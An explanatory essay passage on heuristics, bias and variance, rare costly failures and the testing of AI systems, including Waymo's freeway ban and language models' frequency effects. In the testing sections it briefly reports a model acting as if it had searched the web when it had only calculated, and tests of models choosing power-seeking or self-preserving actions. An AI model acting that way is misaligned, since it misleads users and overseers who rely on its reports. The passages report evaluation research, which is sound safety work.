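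In 2003, Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best against stronger alternatives at judging which of two cities was larger: a neural network, two methods that compare each new case with stored examples, and a program that learns decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat all of them when the training set contained up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind with larger training sets. However, the test cases included the training cases, which helped methods that had fitted those cases closely. When Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 and tested only on new cases, take-the-best was ahead at every training set size. Gigerenzer and Brighton add that an analysis of 20 data sets gave the same result for most of them.

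### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

A method can make different predictions when it is trained on different random samples from the same environment. Bias is the difference between its average prediction across samples and the truth. Variance is how much its predictions differ from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

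Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10. One method always gives an estimate of 9, whatever the data. Its bias is −1 and its variance is zero, so its squared error is 1. Another method averages n independent, unbiased measurements, each with a variance of 16, so its expected squared error is 16/n. With four measurements that error is 4, and it falls below the fixed estimate's error only with more than 16 measurements. But if the true value were 20, the fixed estimate would have a squared error of 121, and more data would not reduce it.

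A simple curve can predict better than a complex one that fits the data more closely. Gigerenzer and Brighton took random samples of 30 days from London's temperature record for 2000 and fitted polynomials of different degrees to them. A polynomial of higher degree can bend more often. Higher degrees always fitted the samples better, but degree 4 predicted the other days best. In a made-up climate whose true curve had degree 3, a degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, although only the degree-2 curve was biased.

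Take-the-best's advantage has to come from lower variance, because its rivals can reproduce any pattern of answers it gives and so have no more bias. Regression estimates how the cues vary together, and with few observations those estimates change a lot from sample to sample, whereas take-the-best rates each cue separately. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this explanation with a "greedy" version of take-the-best, which rates each cue only on the pairs that earlier cues have left undecided. This version takes more computation and uses more information about the cues, but it reduced accuracy on the city task to roughly the level of the complicated rivals.

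Ordinary take-the-best outperformed the greedy version in an artificial environment where every cue was strongly related to the outcome. The greedy version did better in a second artificial environment, where the cues were uncorrelated and their validities followed a noncompensatory pattern, even though this is the textbook environment for take-the-best, which has no bias there. Differences in variance accounted for almost all of the gap in both cases. So noncompensatory cues don't guarantee that take-the-best is the best choice. The amount of data and the correlations between the cues also matter.

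Investment is an extreme case, because returns are noisy and their history is short. The 1/N rule divides money equally among N assets and uses no past data. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared it with 14 optimising models on seven investment problems, giving the models ten years of data to choose the next month's portfolio. Of the 15 methods, 1/N ranked first on one measure of risk-adjusted returns and fifth on another, and no model consistently earned more.

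### Heuristics as strong priors

If ignoring information lowers variance, using it more cautiously might do so at a lower cost in bias. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), work this out mathematically. Their starting point is ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

The first term is the sum of the squared prediction errors on the training data, where y is the outcomes and X is the cue values. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a penalty θ. If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A positive θ has the same effect as a prior belief that the weights are close to zero, and a larger θ corresponds to a stronger belief.

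Parpart and colleagues also assume that the direction of each cue is known, for instance that a better league position never makes a football team less likely to win. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach one. Only the ratios matter when comparing two options, so in the limit the method becomes tallying, which counts the cues favouring each option.

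The derivation of take-the-best uses a different prior, which suppresses information about how the cues vary together but keeps each cue's validity. When this prior is infinitely strong, the model rates cues just as take-the-best does. The derivation then adds a rule that the single strongest cue decides, so the prior explains why take-the-best ignores correlations between cues but not why it relies on only one cue.

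The prior can take any strength between the two extremes, so ordinary regression and the heuristics are end points of one scale. Parpart and colleagues tested the whole scale on the same 20 data sets, and intermediate priors predicted best in all of them. For their first model, this held whether they trained it on 10, 20 or 115 pairs. They also found that, in predicting which of two houses sold for more, take-the-best beat ordinary regression after training on 20 pairs but lost to it after training on 100.

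They conclude that discarding information is never optimal in principle, because someone with the right prior can always use it. This is compatible with Gigerenzer and Brighton's results, since ordinary regression has no useful prior and a heuristic can easily beat it. But the simulations measure accuracy on test data for each strength of prior, so they show that a better intermediate setting exists, and a person who has seen only ten pairs would still have to find it. Take-the-best and tallying have strong inductive biases that need no tuning, and they work well in environments that roughly match those biases.

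### Choosing a heuristic

Someone with several heuristics has to know which one suits the situation. Working out the expected result of each would require the information and computation that heuristics are supposed to save. Bishop considers this a serious problem for the whole programme. The more closely a heuristic fits one type of environment, the worse it will do in others, and the conditions that favour take-the-best are complicated and hard to see. In one test he cites, shares chosen by investors' name recognition did better over six months than those chosen by the other strategies. Nobody could tell whether the heuristic suited the stock market or had succeeded by luck, so nobody knew whether to use it again.

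Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that people rarely choose from the full list because memory narrows it. Someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players can use recognition but has no facts for take-the-best, while someone who knows a lot about both can't use recognition. Feedback has a larger effect on which heuristic people choose. In a model by Rieskamp and Otto, success with a heuristic makes a person more likely to use it again. Their experiments found that people moved towards take-the-best where cues differed widely in importance and towards a weighted sum where they didn't. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a computational model of how people could discover such heuristics.

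Learning from feedback takes many trials, though. Newell and Shanks gave participants four cues with validities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69 and let them practise 60 times. Only three of the 16 participants then looked up the cues in the right order. Gigerenzer and Brighton object that even with perfect memory a person would need at least 100 trials to learn that the third cue is better than the fourth. The criticism is fair, but it also means that people outside the laboratory will often have the order wrong. But swapping two cues of nearly equal validity lowers accuracy only slightly, and even a random order got 65% in the tests above.

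When people know little about the cues, they can also change the stopping rule and continue until two cues point to the same option, rather than stopping at the first cue that separates the options. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that a substantial share of people do this while a problem is new to them.

Whether people use take-the-best is also in dispute. In 2006, Bishop called the evidence for a natural tendency to use such heuristics "spotty". In one study, participants followed its search, stopping and decision rules in 75%, 80% and 89% of cases, but only a third followed all three almost all the time. Bergert and Nosofsky later tested take-the-best against a weighted sum for each participant and concluded that the vast majority used take-the-best. There is fairly good evidence that people adapt to their environment, at least where feedback is quick and the environment stays the same.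 But Todd and Gigerenzer wrote in 2007 that how people recognise which type of environment they are in was an open question. Designers of AI systems that have to detect unfamiliar cases face a similar question.

### Memory and the return of old information

Some heuristics don't involve a choice between strategies. Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), argue that forgetting is an adaptation to how often information becomes useful again. If C is the effort of searching memory, G is the gain from finding the right item, and p is the probability that a person needs a given item now, then looking for that item is worthwhile only while pG is greater than C. A good memory would therefore make the items most likely to be needed the easiest to recall.

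To estimate p, they looked at three records of what people had to remember: 730 days of *New York Times* headlines, speech to children by parents and others, and nearly five years of Anderson's e-mail. For the headlines and e-mail, they used the previous 100 days to predict whether a word or a sender would appear on day 101. For speech, they used the previous 100 utterances. A word's chance of appearing in the next day's headlines was about equal to the share of earlier headlines it had appeared in. The chance was 0.76 times the earlier share for speech and 0.9 times for e-mail.

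The odds of needing an item also fell as a power function of the time since its last appearance. In the headlines, the odds were proportional to the number of days raised to the power of −0.73. Each doubling of the delay therefore reduced the odds by about 40%, whether from one day to two or from 20 days to 40. Under exponential decay, each additional day would instead reduce the odds by the same fraction.

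Human forgetting follows a power function as well. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much less effort it took to relearn lists of nonsense syllables after delays of between 20 minutes and 31 days. According to Anderson and Schooler, the percentage of effort saved was about 47.56 · T^(−0.126), where T is the delay in hours, so savings fall by only about 8% with each doubling of the delay. Their theory predicts the shape of the curve, but they don't expect the exponents to match, because recall depends on more than the probability of needing an item.

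It also predicts a less obvious effect of spacing study sessions. When people study something twice, they remember it better on a test soon afterwards if the two sessions were close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions were far apart. All three records showed the same pattern. A name that appears twice in one week and then disappears probably belonged to a passing story, while one that appears twice in two months is more likely to return.

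A match on practice, delay and spacing at once is unlikely to be a coincidence, although Anderson and Schooler admit that it could be. The choice of records is a bigger problem, because human memory didn't evolve to deal with newspapers or e-mail. The explanation works only if the things people needed to remember in the distant past recurred in a similar way, or if memory adjusts to its surroundings during a person's life. The similarity between three such different records makes the first possibility more plausible, but doesn't test it.

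### Evolved heuristics and mismatch

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides call the environment for which evolution has prepared a species its environment of evolutionary adaptedness. They define it as a statistical composite of the conditions that the species' ancestors faced, weighted by how often each condition occurred and how much it affected survival and reproduction. These are the same two weights as in V(h; P), with reproductive success as the utility. The composite isn't a single place or period, such as the African savannah in the Stone Age, and it can differ from one trait to another. It gives no weight to conditions that no ancestor met.

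Mayflies have to lay their eggs in water, which they find by one cue. Light reflected from water is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly from side to side. In 1998, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics reported that mayflies were laying their eggs on dry asphalt roads, where the eggs die. Smooth, dark asphalt also polarises light horizontally, sometimes more strongly than a nearby stream does, so the insects can prefer the road. A second check, such as whether the surface is wet, would prevent the mistake, but it would have brought almost no benefit as long as nearly every surface that polarised light this way was water.

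Researchers studying mayflies can observe both the cue and the old environment, since streams still exist. Those studying human behaviour often have to guess what the ancestral environment was like, and they can easily choose one that makes a given behaviour look sensible. An explanation of this kind is much stronger if it predicts something new, as Anderson and Schooler's did with the spacing of study sessions.

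### Which environment should be the standard?

The choice of environment was also an issue in the dispute between Gigerenzer and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had made heuristics famous in the 1970s as a source of errors. In one of their best-known experiments, Kahneman and Tversky asked whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V is more common as the first or the third letter of English words. Two-thirds of the participants chose the first position for most of the letters, but all five are more common in the third. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind, and that words are easier to recall by their first letter.

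Gigerenzer and Brighton object that most consonants are more common in the first position, so the five letters were an unusual sample. A person who answers "first" for every consonant would be right more often than not. When Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters, people's estimates roughly followed the true frequencies, although they were too high for rare cases and too low for common ones. Neither the number of words people could recall nor the speed of recall predicted the estimates.

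The same objection applies to the evidence for take-the-best. Its supporters chose the 20 data sets, presented every task as a choice between two options, and usually split numerical cues at the median to turn them into yes-or-no cues. Parpart and colleagues' results show that such choices can affect which method does better. Heuristics could beat regression when the methods had to learn the direction of each cue from the data, but regression beat tallying when the directions were known in advance. To show that a heuristic is reliable, researchers therefore need to test it on a representative sample of the situations people will face, and neither side has a neutral way to draw that sample.

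Kahneman and Tversky also defined error differently, as an answer that conflicts with an established fact or an accepted rule of arithmetic, logic or statistics. For example, suppose 1% of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so a woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that only 16% of people gave this answer when the question used percentages, but 46% did when it used numbers of women. They had changed only the form of the information, so that form is part of the environment that a way of reasoning can fit well or badly.

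Gigerenzer also argued that probabilities of single events are meaningless on one respectable view of probability, so people can't be wrong about them. Bishop notes that this fits badly with an experiment that helped people correct their answers. On Bishop's most charitable reading, Gigerenzer wanted to show that breaking a rule of probability is a poor definition of error. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that many of their findings concerned frequencies, so an argument about single events doesn't apply to those findings.

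Bishop prefers to judge a method by how often it gives true answers over the long run and how easy it is to use. A person who follows take-the-best on these grounds will sometimes reach a false conclusion that the ignored cues would have prevented. Bishop argues that if the heuristic is more accurate than the person's own judgement, following it every time leads to fewer mistakes. Counting mistakes ignores how serious they are, so this defence works only if the mistakes the heuristic adds aren't much more serious than those it prevents.

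## When rare situations outweigh common ones

An error rate gives a missed burglar the same weight as a needless walk to check a door. Scott Alexander's *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this problem with a story about a security guard in a building that almost nobody tries to rob. Every noise he investigates turns out to be the wind, so he stops investigating. He is still right 99.9% of the time, but Alexander argues that he no longer provides any value, because a rock with "There are no robbers" written on it would be right just as often.

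### Accuracy and value

The value of a judgement is how much better people's decisions turn out with it than without it. If the guard ignores every noise, the outcome is the same as if nobody were listening, so his judgement is worth nothing, however accurate it is. A more alert guard might notice 90% of robbers but raise a false alarm at 2% of harmless noises. The table compares the two guards over 1,000 noises, of which an average of one is made by a robber. A false alarm counts as a loss of one unit, and a robber the guard notices does no damage.

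| Guard | Errors | Loss if a missed robbery costs 1,000 units | Loss if a missed robbery costs 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every noise | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 21 |

The alert guard makes 20 times as many errors but is far better to have if a robbery is very costly. More generally, let r be the share of noises that are robbers, h the share of robbers that the guard notices, and f the share of harmless noises that lead to a false alarm. If a missed robbery costs L and a false alarm costs c, then acting on the guard's alarms is better than ignoring every noise when

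L / c > (f / h) · (1 − r) / r

Here the right-hand side is about 22, so the alert guard is worth listening to if a missed robbery is more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Why the useless rule survives

In another of Alexander's stories, a queen appoints experts to watch a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of them study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm, and the queen punishes them for it. Others always report that the volcano isn't erupting, and she promotes them. After 500 years only the second group is left, and the volcano erupts without warning.

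About 96% of 40-year careers pass without an eruption, so an expert who never gives a warning will usually retire with a perfect record. Alexander points out that false alarms are more common than missed disasters, so people who never raise an alarm look more accurate over any realistic period.

The rule also misleads anyone who consults these experts. Someone who is 99.9% sure there will be no eruption might hear several experts agree and become 99.999% sure. That would be reasonable if the experts' evidence raised the odds a hundredfold, from about 1,000 to 1 to about 100,000 to 1. But if they are all following a rule the person already knew, their agreement adds no evidence, and the person should still be 99.9% sure.

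### Replies to Alexander

The blogger thezvi, in *Rock is Strong*, replies that besides judging noises, a guard deters thieves and satisfies the insurer by being present. A reader of Astral Codex Ten adds that a building with a rock in the guard's chair would attract more robbers. The 99.9% therefore depends partly on having a guard there. Even a lazy guard, unlike a rock, would also react to the sound of things being smashed.

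A more serious objection is that false alarms can do a lot of harm. Alexander also describes a doctor who tells every patient that it's nothing, and who misses two or three cases of cancer or something equally terrible in her career. thezvi estimates that she would see 160,000 patients in 40 years. If she missed three cancers and could have prevented two of the deaths, more thorough examinations would save one patient in 80,000 and lead to unnecessary tests and treatment for many others. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten notes that evacuating a nursing home before a hurricane will almost surely kill some residents who would have survived if they had stayed.

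In these cases, ignoring most warnings may well be the right policy. But to know that, we need the costs L and c and the quality of the warnings, and we can't get any of these from the 99.9% figure.

Scoring people on the probabilities they give, rather than on yes-or-no answers, would help, though slowly. Suppose one volcano expert always puts the yearly chance of an eruption at one in a million, and another at the correct one in 1,000. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The first expert's penalty averages 0.0138 per year and the second's 0.0079. But the first expert has the lower penalty until the volcano erupts, which probably won't happen during either career. The better-known Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is almost the same for both experts even in the long run,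 averaging 0.001000 and 0.000999.

The queen could instead make the rare situation more common for her experts. One of thezvi's suggestions is to dump something strange-smelling near the volcano from time to time and see which experts report it. She could also work out how often warnings should occur, and become suspicious when they stop.

Whether an accuracy rate is high enough also depends on how often someone makes the judgement. In a comment on thezvi's post, a former lifeguard estimates that someone was drowning in about one of every 100,000 checks of the pool. A lifeguard who never looked at the water and assumed no one was drowning would be right 99.999% of the time. But at one check every 20 seconds for eight hours a day, that lifeguard would miss a drowning swimmer about every 70 working days.

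### Imitation and rare hazards

Training an AI model can go wrong in the same way, because the training loss is usually an average over all situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. The model assigns a probability to each path the car might take, and its loss is low if it gave a high probability to the path the human driver took. On a wide road, many slightly different paths are fine, and model A is better than model B at predicting how drivers spread out across them. But when a rare hazard appears, model A gives a 50% probability to hitting it, while model B is much more likely to avoid it.

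An example with invented numbers shows how model A can still have the lower average loss. The loss in each scene is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the human's choice. If the human avoids a hazard and model A gave avoidance a probability of 50%, its loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If model B gave avoidance a probability of 99.9%, its loss is about 0.001. When one scene in 100,000 contains a hazard, model B's advantage on hazards lowers its average loss by only about 0.000007, so model A has the lower average if its loss on ordinary scenes is just 0.00001 lower.

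Frequency is only part of the problem. Model A's logarithmic loss for giving a collision a 50% chance is 0.69, however bad the collision is. More data of the same kind would not help. Standard learning theory, known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, gives guarantees about a model's average loss on new examples from the training distribution, and model A could satisfy such a guarantee perfectly.

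### Requirements with thresholds

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a framework called Aligned-PAC learning, which replaces the single average with a large collection of requirements. Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ). The loss function ℓ measures one kind of failure, the distribution D gives the situations in which to measure it, and the threshold τ is the highest acceptable average loss. For example, one requirement might limit the imitation loss in ordinary traffic, and another might limit the collision rate in hazardous scenes alone. A further distribution, T, gives the probability of drawing each requirement. The aim is to find the model h with the lowest value of

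Pr [ average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ ], with (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T

which is the probability of failing a randomly drawn requirement.

Each requirement has its own distribution, so hazards can count for a lot in T no matter how rare they are on the road. The thresholds prevent routine gains from offsetting hazard failures. Suppose there are nine routine requirements with a threshold of 0.30 and one hazard requirement with a threshold of 0.01. Model A has a loss of 0.20 on each routine requirement and 0.50 on the hazard one, while model B has losses of 0.28 and 0.005. Model A has the lower average loss, 0.23 versus 0.25, even with hazards given a tenth of the weight. But it fails the hazard requirement, while model B meets all ten. Model A's routine losses are already below 0.30, so lowering them further would not reduce the number of requirements it fails.

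The paper also describes a way to train for this objective. Each round trains a new model with more weight on the requirements that earlier models failed, and the final system picks one of these models at random each time it is used. This system provably meets all the training requirements if a single model could meet them with some slack and every round of training works nearly as well as possible. However, the number of rounds proven sufficient is far from practical: 24,355 for 100 requirements, a slack of 0.1 and 95% confidence. The guarantee also covers only the average over the models, so an individual model could still be dangerous.

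### Testing on new requirements

A model might meet its training requirements but fail others from T. To measure this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the threshold of each requirement, or zero if it doesn't, and square it. The "mis-alignment gap" is the mean of these squares over T minus their mean over the training requirements. With all losses and thresholds between 0 and 1, a tester can estimate the gap to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, by drawing

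N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² new requirements, with k = 1/ε examples of each

and rounding both numbers up. The tester also makes N random draws from the training requirements, with k new examples each time. For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95%,

N = 8 · 4.382 / 0.01 ≈ 3,506 and k = 10

so the whole test takes 2 · 3,506 · 10 = 70,120 examples, however large the model is.

The gap between the two means can be off by up to 0.1, because each mean can be off by up to 0.05. Averaging over 3,506 draws leaves a sampling error of up to 0.025 in each mean. Using only k = 10 examples per requirement adds a bias of up to 1/(4k) = 0.025, because random fluctuations above the threshold look like violations and fluctuations below it don't cancel them.

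An error of 0.1 is quite large, because a model that met 90% of the requirements and failed the rest as badly as possible would have a mean square of 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01 with this method would take about 70 million examples. A more elaborate estimator needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and the paper proves that no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

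A pass-or-fail test needs far fewer examples. The tester draws 60 requirements, tries 35 examples of each (2,100 in total), and accepts the model only if it passes all 60. A model whose true loss is more than 0.1 above the threshold on over 10% of the requirements in T has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, a model that only just meets its thresholds can fail by bad luck.

Both tests assume that developers fix the model beforehand and draw the new requirements independently from T. If they change the model in response to the results, they need a new sample. They also need a T that represents what they want, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to construct one. In the formula V(h; P), a situation's weight comes from its frequency and its stakes, whereas developers choose the weights in T. They can give a known hazard as much weight as it deserves, but a hazard that nobody has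 included in a requirement gets no weight. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements, but warn that the agent and the model might have the same blind spots.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value for which this probability is 5%:

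(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If p were any higher, at least one failure would have occurred more than 95% of the time.

A thousand trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. To conclude that rare situations are below the 0.042% crossover in the earlier example, a tester would need about 7,100 cases without a rare one. If a system passes a million trials and people then use it a billion times, up to 3,000 failures would be consistent with the test. The bound on the expected loss per use is 3/n times the loss from a failure, so if that loss is a hundred times larger, the same bound requires a hundred times as many trials. The pass-or-fail test above follows the same rule. With 60 requirements, 3/n is 5%, and the bound is twice that because 35 examples are guaranteed only about a 50% chance of revealing a serious violation.

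The 3/n rule assumes that the tester chose n in advance. In practice, developers look at results as they come in and stop when the results seem good enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs a bound that is valid no matter when the tester stops. It gives an upper limit on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure that hasn't yet appeared in the test. The paper leaves out kinds that have already appeared because developers can fix or plan for them.

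Li and colleagues tried their bound on 5,001 recorded sessions in which coding agents worked for real users, and sorted the failures into 538 kinds. In 1,000 simulated tests, the true probability of a new kind of failure started at around 15% and fell slowly. The test needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that this probability was below 10%. When a cheap automatic judge did most of the labelling, the test needed only 896 fully reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. Li and colleagues also note that their bound ignores how much harm a failure does. No method based on sampling can limit the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

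### Forecasting failures that tests have missed

The 3/n rule uses only whether each trial failed, but a tester can learn more by measuring how close each one came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability p that a given query will make a model produce a harmful answer. Even if a model refuses every query in a test, p may be 1% for some queries and one in a million for others. The queries with the highest p often account for most of the risk in deployment.

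Jones and colleagues assume that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the worst query has a p of 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000, then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more reductions by a third give 3.1 and 2.0, so the forecast p for the worst query is about 4.6% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

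They tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions under different instructions, with an average error of five percentage points. The method assumes that the test queries are drawn from the same distribution as the queries in deployment.

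Even then, the forecast can be far too low. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. This can happen when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test. If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on the rare kind, no forecaster who sees only the common ones can do better.

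They therefore propose training the model so that small tests forecast its behavior more accurately. During training, they repeatedly split the available inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast one from the other, and adjust the model to reduce the error. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for an agent that has to avoid traps in a grid. It also lowered the worst-case risk in both. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 3.2. The training has to include examples of the rare inputs, so it helps with hazards that developers already know about and expect to be missing from future small tests.

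OpenAI has tried forecasting ordinary failure rates from realistic conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. A standard test made of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those kinds, the method was right 92% of the time and the standard test 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, against an actual rate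 of 35.2, for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. For about 120,000 sessions of an internal coding agent, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When this model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a third model could no longer tell the simulated sessions from real ones. However realistic the simulations are, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated ones.

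### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to company data in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles up to the end of June 2026. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found nearly the same reduction, 81%, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes and found that another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind in 48 of them. Waymo's own mistakes mostly came from too much caution.

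On November 11, 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes two incidents behind the decision. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, citing the company's recall filing, reports eleven incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury.

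The crash statistics and the ban are compatible. A car that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury rate, even if it narrowly misses a worker. Jacobs also points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the Institute's data come mostly from city streets. They therefore contain very little evidence about freeways. Infobae quotes a similar complaint from Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks that aggregate safety figures can make unusual cases seem less important than they are.

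By the 3/n rule, Waymo's cars would need to handle about 3,000 closures without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that they wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000. Millions of ordinary miles don't reduce that number. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because of similar incidents, and CBS News reports that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action.

Nobody was hurt, but a car that enters a closure at freeway speed could kill several workers. The ban will lead some passengers to switch to human drivers, who crash more often on the roads where researchers have compared the two, though it leaves Waymo's city service in place, where the evidence for its safety is strongest. In effect, California has set a separate requirement for closures and similar situations, and Waymo can't make up for failing it with a good average elsewhere. Waymo is still testing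 on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it can gather the missing evidence much faster by seeking out or staging closures than by driving more ordinary miles.

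## How frequency in training shapes what a language model does well

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a large body of text, and its training loss is an average over that text. Common kinds of text therefore shape the model more than rare ones. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that the effect would appear even in tasks such as decoding a cipher, where the right answer doesn't depend on how common it is. Like Anderson and Schooler in their account of forgetting, they derived a system's strengths and weaknesses from the problem it developed to solve. They expected a model to do better if the task is common in its training text, if the correct output is probable text and, to a lesser degree, if the input is too.

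### Why probable answers win

A neural network usually gets better at a task with more examples of it, which explains why common tasks should be easier. The argument about outputs is less obvious and uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(output) is how likely the output is before we look at the input. If only one output fits the input, P(input | output) is zero for all the others and P(output) makes no difference. But a trained model estimates P(input | output) only roughly, so some wrong outputs keep a little probability, and a high enough P(output) can then make one of them more likely than the right output. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does.

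The cipher rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". If a model takes "bjy" as input, it might count those letters as 99 times better evidence for "owl" than for "own". But after the words "a bridge of their", "own" might be 1,000 times as likely as "owl", so the model wrongly favours "own" by about 10 to 1. If the coded word is "bja" instead, the same model favours "own" by 99,000 to 1. It decodes the letters equally well in both cases, but it is reliable only when the answer is a word likely to appear in that context.

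### The cipher test

To test this, McCoy and colleagues used three sets of 100 sentences. The first set came from a news site. They made the second by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and the third by shuffling the words in those altered sentences until they barely resembled language. The rule for decoding rot-13 is the same for all three sets, but GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and only 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, its accuracy fell from 97% to 53%.

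The errors also went in the predicted direction. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in ordinary sentences to a similar but improbable one. When decoding these sentences, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the probable word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "collaborate with otters" as "collaborate with others". The probability of the input had a weaker effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13 instead of decoding them, it scored 21% on probable sentences and 11% on improbable ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

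### Common and rare versions of one task

There are 25 ways to shift the alphabet, and anyone who can undo one can undo the rest. In a large sample of web text, the most common shifts were 1 (the simplest example), 3 (which Julius Caesar used), and 13 (which people use in online forums to hide spoilers). GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on each of the other 22 shifts, including 2.

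When GPT-4 couldn't decode a message, it often wrote something famous instead. For example, it turned a sentence about a doctor of humanities, encoded with a shift of 10, into the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. This fits the argument from Bayes' rule, because a model that gets little information from the input has to rely on what is probable in general.

GPT-4 showed the same pattern on other pairs of tasks:

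| Common version | Score | Rare version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" to words | 39% | Use an invented variant that adds "-uv" | 13% |

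GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), and those two orders are mentioned about equally often in web text. Alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, so GPT-4 may do worse at reverse alphabetical order because it is rarer, not because reversing an order is harder.

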